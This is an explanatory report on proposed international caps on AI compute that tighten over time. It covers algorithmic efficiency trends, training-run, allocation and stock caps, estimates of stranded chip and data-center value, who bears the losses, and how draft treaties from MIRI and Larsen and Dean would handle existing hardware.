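# Stranded compute under falling caps: losses, compensation and the states that could block an agreement

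## What a falling compute cap is and who holds the chips

A falling compute cap is an international limit on the computing power that firms and governments may use for advanced artificial intelligence. The limit tightens over time, either on a schedule or through repeated decisions. No such agreement is in force, but several groups have drafted versions, mostly because they fear that developers will build AI systems that nobody can control. Any version that works will leave some very expensive hardware underused, so it matters who owns that hardware and where it is.

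"Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI models, and also the chips that supply it. Training produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to answer users. Developers measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The largest training runs have probably used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

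Chips differ widely in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used chip from the American designer Nvidia. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides a chip's peak speed on 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit is rough because two chips with the same peak speed can perform quite differently on real work. A treaty that issued quotas in H100-equivalents would therefore favor owners whose chips do better than their rating.

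### Why the cap has to fall

Developers can build better models by using more compute or by using it more efficiently, since better algorithms or data let them reach the same capability with fewer operations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in the compute of the largest training runs at about fivefold a year and cites a 2024 study that found efficiency gains of roughly two- to sixfold. A fixed cap stops the growth in compute but not the gains in efficiency.

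Suppose governments forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations, and the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. After one year, a developer at the limit can train a model that would have needed 3 × 10²⁴ operations at the start. After four years, the developer can legally train a model that would originally have needed 81 times the limit.

In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the earliest writers on AI risk, called in TIME magazine for a ceiling on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI system. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* asked governments to "move it downward over the coming years" as training became more efficient.

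The arithmetic is easy. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, the cap after *t* years must equal the starting cap divided by *g* multiplied by itself *t* times. Choosing *g* is the hard part. For a cap that starts at 10²⁴ operations:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Cap after 1 year | Cap after 3 years | Cap after 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 5 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²² |
| 3× | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.7 × 10²² | 4.1 × 10²¹ |
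| 6× | 1.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| 10× | 10²³ | 10²¹ | 10¹⁹ |

Sixteen H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed perform about 4 × 10²² operations in a month. At threefold gains, the cap falls to that level in roughly three years. By then, a cap that at first affected only large clusters would also apply to small companies and university departments.

For some time, the standard estimate was that the compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls threefold a year, which now looks low. That figure comes from a 2024 study of pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a more direct method, comparing models of similar capability to see how fast their training compute fell. It found a median of about tenfold a year, in a range from 2 to 400, but calls the method quite unreliable. The newest overall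 estimate is in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026). In it, Anson Ho, who worked on the threefold study, gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50, though he isn't confident in this estimate. These studies rest on a handful of models with known training compute, and some assume that every laboratory has equally good software at any given date. One critic, Parker Whitfill, argued that because of this assumption, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of Ho's own papers had found.

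Better evidence came in December 2026 from an article by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's report on the article, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this bad news for agreements that rely on tracking compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models. Another user replied that Anthropic's strongest models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

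Anthropic had supported a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the starting point for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers. Since June 2026 it has recommended a lower threshold of 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. The threshold only determines which developers the rules cover and doesn't prohibit anything, but it had to fall for the same reason a cap would.

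A cap might also slow efficiency gains, and the cap could then fall more gently than the table suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that many measured gains came from a few innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. The main example is the switch from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformers behind today's language models. Epoch AI reads the experiments as showing that a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶. Developers who can't train larger models would miss gains of this kind.

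It is unclear how much comfort to take from this. The experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, and the paper extrapolates to 10²³, which is 100,000 times more. In the year before Ho wrote, capabilities also rose without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains that more easily. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, is a source of better data that would still be available under a cap. DistilBERT, an early case, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. The large models that firms trained before the cap would still exist, and small training runs could catch up with them quickly, though distillation alone wouldn't produce more capable models.

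The most recent data doesn't settle the rate either. OpenAI has published figures on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a raw model predicts text. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then released two years of research and several larger runs almost at once. If that's right, part of the speedup reflects more compute rather than a fall in the compute needed, and the sevenfold figure doesn't belong in the table above.

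Loss also doesn't capture improvements made after pre-training. Radar Digital reported that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. A cap that counted only pre-training would leave this source of improvement unrestricted.

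Plausible rates range from 2 to 50, so a schedule fixed years ahead would almost certainly be wrong. Some institution would have to keep resetting the cap as evidence arrived, so anyone financing a data center in 2027 could not know what its chips would be allowed to do in 2030.

### Three kinds of cap

A training-run cap limits the total operations used to train any one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ operations. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 exceeded that limit, at about 4 × 10²⁴. The chips could still serve existing models to customers, so their owner would mainly lose any extra income that a huge connected cluster earns because it can train the next model.

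An allocation cap limits the share of a firm's compute that may go to making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for such research. Their plan would cut this to about 20% and raise the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. Most of the rest would go to safety research and checks for misuse. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. All the chips would stay in use under this plan, but the firm would have well over twice as much capacity to sell to customers. If its rivals did the same, prices would probably drop.

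A stock cap limits how many AI chips a state or firm may own, operate or produce. Pure examples are rare. The closest in the draft by Scher and colleagues is a ban on keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities, though this restricts where chips are kept and doesn't limit their total number. Yudkowsky's article demanded the shutdown of all large GPU clusters, which amounts to a stock cap close to zero. Under a stock cap, owners lose the use of the chips themselves, and a falling cap takes more chips every year.

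Most of the terms used here come from environmental policy. A stranded asset is one that loses value before the end of its expected life because a rule, technology or market changes. Grandfathering reduces the loss by exempting existing assets from a new rule, or by giving out free permits in proportion to past holdings or use. Benchmarking also gives out free permits, but it calculates them by multiplying output by a standard rate of use, so operators get no extra permits for past waste.

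In a buyback, a government or fund purchases assets in order to retire, convert or control them. Compensation is broader and means payment for a loss that a rule causes, whether or not the asset changes hands. A side payment buys a state's consent to an agreement, even if the state has lost nothing. A state can hold out for a side payment if it is a veto player, meaning an actor whose consent is required for a policy or agreement to go through. The MIRI draft makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council, so there are at least two veto players.

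### Where the chips stand, who owns them and who makes them

A compute-rich state is one whose territory or firms hold a large share of the world's AI chips. That "or" covers quite different situations.

The world's AI chips added up to more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026 and together need over 10 gigawatts of power, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. ("Hyperscalers" are the largest operators of data centers.) Google has the most, with about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, and about three quarters of that runs on chips it designed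 itself.

The best-known AI developers mostly rent their compute. OpenAI rents chiefly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI, is the exception and owns most of what it uses. A cap on training runs would therefore disrupt OpenAI's plans directly, but the idle chips would belong to other companies. Ownership can also be hard to establish. Epoch AI notes that outside investors own part of some data centers through joint ventures, and that other data centers serve as collateral for loans. A fund set up to compensate "the owner" would face claims from several parties, including lenders.

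By nationality of owner, the American share is at least 71%, not counting SpaceX, CoreWeave and smaller firms. China's share is much smaller, but harder to estimate. Huawei, its leading chip designer, had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March 2026, according to *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026). At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, those chips amount to about 690,000 H100-equivalents, less than a twentieth of the January world total. Chinese firms also own older Huawei chips, weaker Nvidia and AMD models made for export to China, and an unknown number of smuggled chips that Epoch AI leaves out of its estimate. A quota based on past holdings would therefore depend on a figure for China that outsiders can't easily check.

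The gap is also visible between individual data centers. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye estimate from satellite images of its cooling equipment that it runs about 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about fourteen times as much, or roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents, which is more than all the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March.

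Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts the site's capital cost at $6.4 billion, or around $79,000 per H100-equivalent, and projects that this will reach $13.3 billion by early 2028 as the site grows to 141,000 H100-equivalents. At that price, China could lose a lot per H100-equivalent, although its total potential loss is much smaller than that of the United States.

China also uses chips that it neither owns nor hosts. Its remote access to foreign clouds is about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and will reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report that cites the South China Morning Post. The 2026 figure alone exceeds the 690,000 above. If a cap cut off that access, Chinese developers would lose a good part of their capacity, but any claim for a stranded asset would belong to a foreign cloud company.

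Public data is thinnest on where the chips are located. Epoch AI breaks down chips by company but not by country, and American cloud firms often build abroad. Its separate directory of large sites covers less than half of the world's stock. This gap matters most for the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia are building large AI campuses with American partners and American chips, and design no leading AI chips of their own. Where an American company owns the hardware, ownership data counts it as American, but the land and power supply belong to the host, which hopes AI will help support its economy after oil. Hosts also have leverage that owners lack, because inspectors need their permission to enter.

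Four American companies, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, design most of the world's AI chips. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces roughly 25 times as much total compute as Huawei. One cause is Huawei's shortage of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory of this kind to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. But Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold over the same period.

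Taiwan's TSMC manufactures the processors that Nvidia designs, South Korean firms supply much of the memory, and the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the most advanced circuits. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands own few AI chips compared with the United States, so a cap on training runs would affect them only by reducing orders. A limit on chip production would shut down part of an export industry.

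## How much value a falling cap would destroy

A cap costs an owner whatever the asset would have earned without it, minus what the asset still earns under it, minus what the owner can get by selling the asset or putting it to another use. All of these are present values, so a dollar due in three years counts for less than a dollar today:

Loss = earnings without the cap − earnings with the cap − resale or conversion value

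If a chip has three years of use left and earns $10,000 a year after running costs, those earnings are worth about $24,900 today at a discount rate of 10%. If a cap forces the owner to switch the chip off after one year, the earnings are worth only $9,100. Selling it then for $3,000 to a university that may still run such chips adds $2,700 in present value, so the owner loses about $13,000.

This calculation does not use the price the owner originally paid. Company accounts start from that price and subtract depreciation each year to get the book value. Book value is easy to look up, but it matches the real loss only if chips lose earning power as fast as the accountants assume.

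People who want a cap would also dispute the first term, expected earnings without a cap. If uncapped AI has a real chance of ending in catastrophe, those earnings are lower than investors forecast, and estimates of the loss built on ordinary commercial forecasts are too high, though nobody can settle by how much.

### Caps on training runs

Final training runs, which produce the finished models, use a small part of developers' compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, 9.6% of it on final runs. The shares come to 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two Chinese developers that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The rest of the spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies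 never released. Three companies is a small sample, and MiniMax's figure depends heavily on a guess about a single model.

OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If they had used half, spent all of it on research and given final training runs the same share as MiniMax, those runs would have used about 11% of the world's AI compute. At OpenAI's ratio it would be 5%, and the true figure must be lower, since these companies also use a lot of chips to serve customers.

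Anthropic's own numbers support this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), as quoted by backslashN, reports that many of the 2026 Claude models that stayed below 10²⁶ operations, counting reinforcement learning, "used considerably less". About 13,000 H100s running at half their peak 8-bit speed can perform 10²⁶ operations in three months. Anthropic probably had the equivalent of a million or more H100s at the end of 2025, so a three-month run of that size would have used little more than 1% of its chips.

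Bigger runs are coming, though. In a forum comment, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next large model will need about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in a slower 16-bit format. That would occupy nearly 400,000 H100s for three months. In that case a cap would free many chips, but the company could still use them for something else.

A ban on big training runs would make some of the other research spending pointless, because that spending exists to prepare the next big run. At a limit of 10²⁴ operations, some of the experiments would themselves be illegal. But a developer under a cap would have good reason to spend more on finding efficient ways to train small models, and a cap that counted only pre-training would push compute into reinforcement learning. Radar Digital reports that Kaplan warns of this shift to reinforcement learning because it could bring safety risks of its own.

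The freed chips would also need paying users. There is good evidence that a cluster one developer no longer needs can find a tenant. SpaceX has rented all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic along with part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI notes that the price may include a large premium, and under a cap no tenant would pay extra for the ability to train a giant model. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) points out in *Financing the AI Buildout* that training works anywhere with cheap power, while many services need chips close to their users. A remote campus built for training would therefore lose some of its value when converted to serving customers, particularly if its owner paid for a very fast internal network that this work doesn't need.

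### Caps on allocation

Under an allocation cap, the chips keep running and the loss comes through prices. In the example from Larsen and Dean, capacity for sale grows by a factor of about 2.7. How far prices would fall depends on the elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which use grows when the price drops by 1%. If every firm made the same shift and nothing else changed, a simple model with constant elasticity gives these results:

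| Elasticity of demand | Change in price | Change in revenue from customers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −86% | −63% |
| 1 | −63% | none |
| 2 | −39% | +64% |

Nobody knows which row is closest. Demand was growing so fast in 2026 that hourly rents for chips rose about 30% in the months before Epoch AI wrote in May. In a market like that, the extra capacity might only stop prices from rising. The drop would be much worse if the cap arrived during a glut.

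When prices fall, much of what the owners lose goes to customers, who pay less and use more. Idle hardware destroys value instead of transferring it. Developers still lose the profits they hoped to make from better models. Cloud companies that have never trained a model would also lose, because their rents would fall with everyone else's, and a compensation scheme that covered only regulated firms would leave them out.

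### Caps on the stock of chips

Suppose a company has bought the same number of identical chips every year for five years and has just installed the latest batch. It writes off each batch in equal steps over five years, then retires it. A stock cap now bans new purchases and, after one year, cuts permitted capacity to one third of what the company had when the cap began. The company keeps its newest chips.

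After that year, the oldest batch has retired and four remain. One third of the original five batches is 1⅔ batches, so the company can run all of its newest batch and two thirds of the next one. If each batch cost 100:

| Age of batch | Book value | Book value kept in use | Book value idled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 2 years | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 3 years | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 4 years | 20 | 0 | 20 |
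| Total | 200 | 120 | 80 |

The cap idles 2⅓ of the four working batches, or 58% of the chips, but only 40% of the remaining book value, because the company gives up its oldest chips, which it has mostly written off.

Real owners are worse off because most of their chips are young. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If each year's batch is instead three times as large as the one before, at the same price per unit of compute, the newest batch makes up two thirds of the total, and the company has to switch off about half of it.

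| | Equal batches | Batches tripling every year |
|---|---|---|
| Working compute idled after one year | 58% | 66% |
| Remaining book value idled | 40% | 62% |
| Idled book value as a share of the starting book value | 27% | 48% |
| The same share if the cut comes after three years | 2% | 20% |

The assumption about prices understates the loss. Spending by the largest cloud firms grew by about 70% in 2025 while compute tripled, so older chips cost more per unit of compute. If spending grows at that rate, the idled share of remaining book value is 70% rather than 62%.

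When the stock is steady, with equal batches of chips, a three-year delay nearly eliminates the loss because most of the chips would have retired anyway. Delay helps much less when the stock is growing, because one very large, recent batch makes up most of the book value.

The firms' spending allows a rough estimate of the loss in dollars. Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026. Computing equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of a new AI campus. If that ratio held for all of their spending, the equipment from those two years would have a book value of around $590 billion after one more year, and idling 62–70% of it would strand roughly $360–410 billion. This estimate includes some spending unrelated to AI, but it leaves out older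 chips and all other owners, so the worldwide figure could well be higher.

The chips that stay on would become more valuable, which the book values don't show. If demand has an elasticity of 1, cutting the supply of compute to one third triples its price, and the remaining chips together earn as much as all of them did before. With an elasticity of 2, total revenue falls by 42%. A stock cap in effect restricts supply as a cartel would, so customers bear part of the loss through higher prices. The price increase depends on customers still wanting the compute, and some of today's demand comes from training that the same agreement would probably ban. A company with mostly new chips might come out ahead, while one with mostly old chips could lose nearly everything.

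### How long a chip keeps its value

All of these book values assume a life of five years, a figure that has been publicly disputed. In 2025, Alphabet and Microsoft depreciated their servers over six years. That January, Meta lengthened its schedule for some equipment to five and a half years, while Amazon cut the life of some servers from six years to five because AI hardware was changing quickly. In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry argued that the real figure was two or three years, and that large technology firms would understate their depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

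An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, also says that new chips displace old ones every two or three years. But a chip displaced from the most demanding work is still worth running as long as the rent it earns covers electricity and other running costs.

Rents for older chips rose in 2026, which counts against Burry's argument. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of one-year contracts for the H100, a chip on sale since 2022, had risen by 40%. It attributes the rise to demand for Anthropic's coding tools, the popularity of open models and a wave of newly funded AI companies. The website Digital Citizen reports that H100 rents rose from just under $2 an hour at the start of the year to nearly $3, and that rents for the even older A100 were rising too.

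Sarı (2026), in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*, has posted prices from 75 providers, grouped by the age of the chip:

| Chips | Median hourly price, October 2024 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released 2024 or later | $2.12 | $5.45 | +157% |
| Released 2020–2023 | $1.35 | $1.60 | +19% |
| Older | $1.77 | $1.06 | −40% |

The mix of listings changes from month to month, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Still, the table suggests that both sides are partly right. Chips three to six years old were holding their price well, but the oldest group had fallen a long way even during a shortage. Nobody has yet seen what a four-year-old AI chip earns in a glut. Sale prices are harder to find than rents, and SemiAnalysis complains that lenders have no good reference for a used chip's value because buyers and sellers deal privately.

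The dispute matters a lot for compensation. In the earlier example, the company with equal batches has to switch off chips with a book value of 80. If chips lose all their value over three years, those chips are worth only 11, and a government that paid book value would give the company about seven times its actual loss. If rents stay as high as they were in 2026, the same payment could be too small.

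A cap would also change chip lifetimes. Old chips lose value mainly because better ones arrive, and a ban on new purchases would stop that. The permitted chips could then stay profitable until they broke down, perhaps well past the end of any depreciation schedule.

### Buildings, power and share prices

A data center's chips lose their value sooner than its building and power infrastructure. For a 200-megawatt campus, Van Nieuwerburgh estimates $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and its cooling, and $0.4 billion for substations and other power infrastructure. The equipment makes up 68% of the value at the start. If the owner writes it off over five years and everything else over twenty, then after four years the equipment is worth $1.1 billion on the books and the rest $2.1 billion. Most of the value stranded by a cap that took effect then would therefore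 be in the building, cooling and power infrastructure. In an ordinary market, the owner would fill the building with new chips. A stock cap would prevent that, so the loss on the building and infrastructure would last more than a few years.

Some of the value might be recoverable. Sites with permits and a large working grid connection are scarce, and Epoch AI stresses that developers can't replace one with an empty field. A factory might want the connection if it could use the location. The building is harder to reuse, because AI racks draw ten or more times as much power as ordinary servers, and few other tenants need the cooling that requires. A long-term power contract could become a pure cost if the owner must pay for electricity that no chip is using.

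Share prices are a different kind of value, since they include expected profits from models that nobody has built yet. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman (2026) calculates that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. A training-run cap could take away a good part of that gain even if every chip stayed busy, because investors would expect slower progress and fewer new products.

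The fall in share prices could easily be the largest loss, and it would come first, because markets would react as soon as an agreement looked likely, long before anyone switched off a chip. It is also the weakest basis for a compensation claim, because share prices move for many reasons and nobody can say how much of a fall reflects the cap rather than ordinary doubts about whether AI will be profitable.

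### Who takes the loss

The large cloud firms have so far paid for most chips with their own money and relied more on outside lenders for the buildings. Lenders typically supply 70–80% of the cost of a data center building, according to Van Nieuwerburgh. Under this arrangement, shareholders would take the early losses from a stock cap, and lenders would take losses next if the buildings stayed empty.

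Investors have committed to lend $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). A company set up for the purpose owns the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which helps to make the chips, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. The lenders of the other $4.5 billion have no such protection and are repaid last, so they receive 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the protected lenders.

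Suppose a stock cap led Anthropic to stop paying while the whole debt was outstanding, and the machines then sold for 20% of the debt. The sale would bring in $6.9 billion, all of which would go to the protected lenders. Broadcom would owe them the remaining $23.1 billion, and the unprotected lenders would lose their $4.5 billion. If the machines sold for nothing, Broadcom would reach the limit on what it has to pay, and the protected lenders would lose $1 billion.

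That assumes Broadcom could pay. Its guarantee makes sense if one customer fails, because another AI company could take over the machines. But a stock cap would hurt Anthropic, the resale value of the machines and Broadcom's own chip business at the same time. Google is similarly exposed because it backs part of the rent on five data centers for Anthropic that carry another $15.2 billion of debt. Much would also depend on whether a lease still binds the tenant when the law forbids it to run the equipment.

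In other deals, the technology company bears the loss indirectly. Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion data center project to the investment firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture borrowed $27 billion against assets of about $30 billion. Meta will rent the site through four-year leases that run from 2029 to 2049, and it can leave at each renewal. If it leaves and the site sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. A cap that emptied the building in 2033 would therefore cost Meta's shareholders a lot of money. Current accounting rules keep the guarantee off Meta's balance sheet.

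The Bank of England puts the large cloud firms' potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion, as reported in EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026). That includes leases, guarantees and commitments to buy equipment as well as ordinary debt. It is about ten times the $360–410 billion of stranded equipment estimated above for the five American firms, though the two figures measure different things and much of the exposure would never become a loss. An example in which a company simply stops buying chips leaves out these commitments. Real companies have already signed for chips, buildings and power that they would no longer be allowed to use, and they or their suppliers would have to absorb the cost.

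Ordinary savers are exposed through both shares and bonds. A pension invested in a broad American stock fund has much of its money in the seven companies in Furman's calculation. The same large cloud firms will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all borrowing by companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Insurers and private-credit funds also lend, often using people's retirement savings.

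Electric utilities could lose too. A utility that builds a substation for a data center expects to recover the cost over many years of bills. If the data center closes early, the utility's shareholders or its other customers pay the rest, unless the contract guarantees a minimum payment. Power infrastructure for new campuses costs about $2 billion per gigawatt at Van Nieuwerburgh's prices.

The damage to the wider economy is uncertain. Furman used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate a halt in construction and the loss of the AI stock gains. He found that American growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the next year and a quarter point lower in the year after, which is well short of a recession. The effect is small largely because so much of the equipment is imported. Spending on data centers and their equipment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, and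 imports made up about 1 percentage point of that, so foreign suppliers would lose many of the orders.

Furman cautions that this result comes from one model. The Bank of England is more worried about the links between lenders. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" in a way that makes stress more likely to spread. A stock cap would strain those links more than a normal fall in share prices, because lenders worldwide would be trying to sell the same machines at once and hardly anyone would be allowed to buy them. Under a training-run cap, the machines would still earn rent, and most of the loans could survive.

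## What draft AI agreements would do with existing chips

How much owners lose depends on what an agreement lets them do with the chips they already have. Four proposals published between November 2025 and November 2026 differ widely. One keeps nearly all chips running under inspection, another moves them to different work, a third lets the stock grow thousands of times larger, and a fourth gets rid of the chips. The fourth also has the clearest offer of compensation for owners.

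### The MIRI draft keeps chips on, under inspection

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues bans new training runs above 10²⁴ operations but lets owners keep running existing models for customers. Further training of existing models has a stricter limit of 10²³ operations, because developers have released many of them for anyone to download and governments can hope to prevent only large modifications. Developers need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors for training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations.

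Under the draft agreement, each member state would have 120 days to list every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared facility. Large data centers would stay where they are and remain privately owned. Smaller owners may have to ship their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, are enough to exceed the limit, so this would affect many small companies and university departments. They would keep legal ownership but might have to pay for transport and space in someone else's building, since the draft doesn't settle who bears those costs.

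The draft agreement has no compensation clause in its first twelve articles, which cover training, chips, research, inspections and enforcement. The United States and China, as the first members of the governing council, would fund the coalition's budget, but that money is for running the agreement. The closest the draft comes to compensation is in its commentary on chip consolidation, which suggests that the American government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays the owner. This applies only under American law, so it gives owners elsewhere no assurance of payment. Eminent domain also fits the plan poorly, since the draft leaves the data centers in private hands.

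Scher and colleagues do consider paying some people, citing a center founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet nuclear scientists in peaceful jobs and suggesting financial incentives for whistleblowers. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would collect contributions from all member states and invite voluntary ones for safety research and beneficial uses of AI. Its budget clause has no fund for chip owners either.

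Owners could still lose a lot. The draft also bans research into better training methods, so AI developers would no longer need much of the compute they now use for it. If the company in Larsen and Dean's example offered all of that compute to customers, its capacity for sale would grow by a factor of 4.4. If every firm did the same and demand had an elasticity of 1, prices would fall by 77%. Customers would also be paying for general models that no longer improved much. Some of the spare capacity could go to narrower systems for medicine, robotics or self-driving cars, which the draft encourages, but nobody knows how much demand there would be.

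The verification rules pose a larger risk to individual owners, who must switch off their chips if inspectors can't tell whether the chips are doing banned work. Scher and colleagues think reliable monitoring built into the chips could take two to five years to develop, and they rely on continuous on-site checks until then. If those checks failed at one site and a chip with three years of use left sat idle for the first two, its owner would lose about 70% of the chip's value, assuming steady yearly earnings and a 10% discount rate.

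Inspectors could also require slower connections between chips, because training needs much more bandwidth than serving a finished model. The owner would still earn money from the chips but would lose most of what was spent on a very fast network. A strict limit might also slow the largest existing models, which run across many chips at once.

The agreement would presume approval for chip sales between member states and denial for sales to anyone else. A broken or surplus chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction, and the owner couldn't sell its parts without permission. The resale or conversion value in the loss formula would therefore be close to zero for old hardware, and could be negative if storage and supervised destruction cost more than the scrap is worth.

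The draft would also help existing chips keep their value by banning research into more efficient AI chips and letting the council limit yearly production to replacements and a modest expansion. These rules would shift much of the loss to Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers, whose sales depend on customers replacing hardware that still works.

The research ban is also meant to keep the draft's compute limits from having to fall. If efficiency tripled each year, the rate Scher and colleagues use, the 16-chip limit on unmonitored clusters would have to drop below one H100-equivalent within three years, and governments would soon be inspecting home computers. The ban would shift more of the loss to AI researchers, many of whom would need other work.

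A ban on ideas might fail because it is harder to check than a ban on large data centers. If it did, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits for thirty days, after which either the United States or China could veto the change. Under the related treaty text, a majority of a 15-member council decides, so a compute-rich state could be outvoted on how many of its own chips remain useful.

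### Why MIRI doesn't retire the chips

MIRI is among the organizations most worried about AI, but its researchers still chose to leave the hardware in place. One reason Scher and colleagues give is that they want people to keep the useful AI services that already exist. Another is that access to chips rewards states for joining, because only members may own large clusters or the factories that make the chips.

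They also believe inspectors can find most of the hardware and tell what it is being used for, and they accept that their argument depends on this. They would consider banning new AI chips altogether if governments couldn't monitor production.

Keeping existing chips intact leaves a short breakout time, which is how long a state would need to build a dangerous system after deciding to break the agreement. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the supply chain, rebuilding might take a decade or more, giving other states years to notice and respond. They describe their choice to keep the chips as a balance between political viability and effectiveness, and admit that they may have got the balance wrong.

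### Pacing moves chips to other work

The November 2026 proposal from Larsen and Dean would let owners keep their existing chips. AI companies would log what their chips do and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. They would then reduce capabilities research to an agreed share of their total compute. That share includes customer conversations that a company later uses for training, so Larsen and Dean put the share for an example company at 66% before the reduction and 20% after it.

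Most of the freed compute goes to customers, but misuse checks and research that doesn't make models more capable, such as safety work, each rise from 4% to 11% of the total. Neither brings in direct income. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on compute, the extra 14 percentage points come to about $1.4 billion.

Only part of the $1.4 billion should count as a loss. Capabilities research is an investment in future models and earns nothing right away, and some of it only keeps a company level with rivals doing the same research. If all of them cut back together, each would give up less profit than its research budget suggests. A company that cut back alone could lose its customers to a competitor with a better model.

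Nobody would compensate the developers, but extra sales could replace some of the expected profits. The fall in rents would affect cloud companies only when their existing leases ended.

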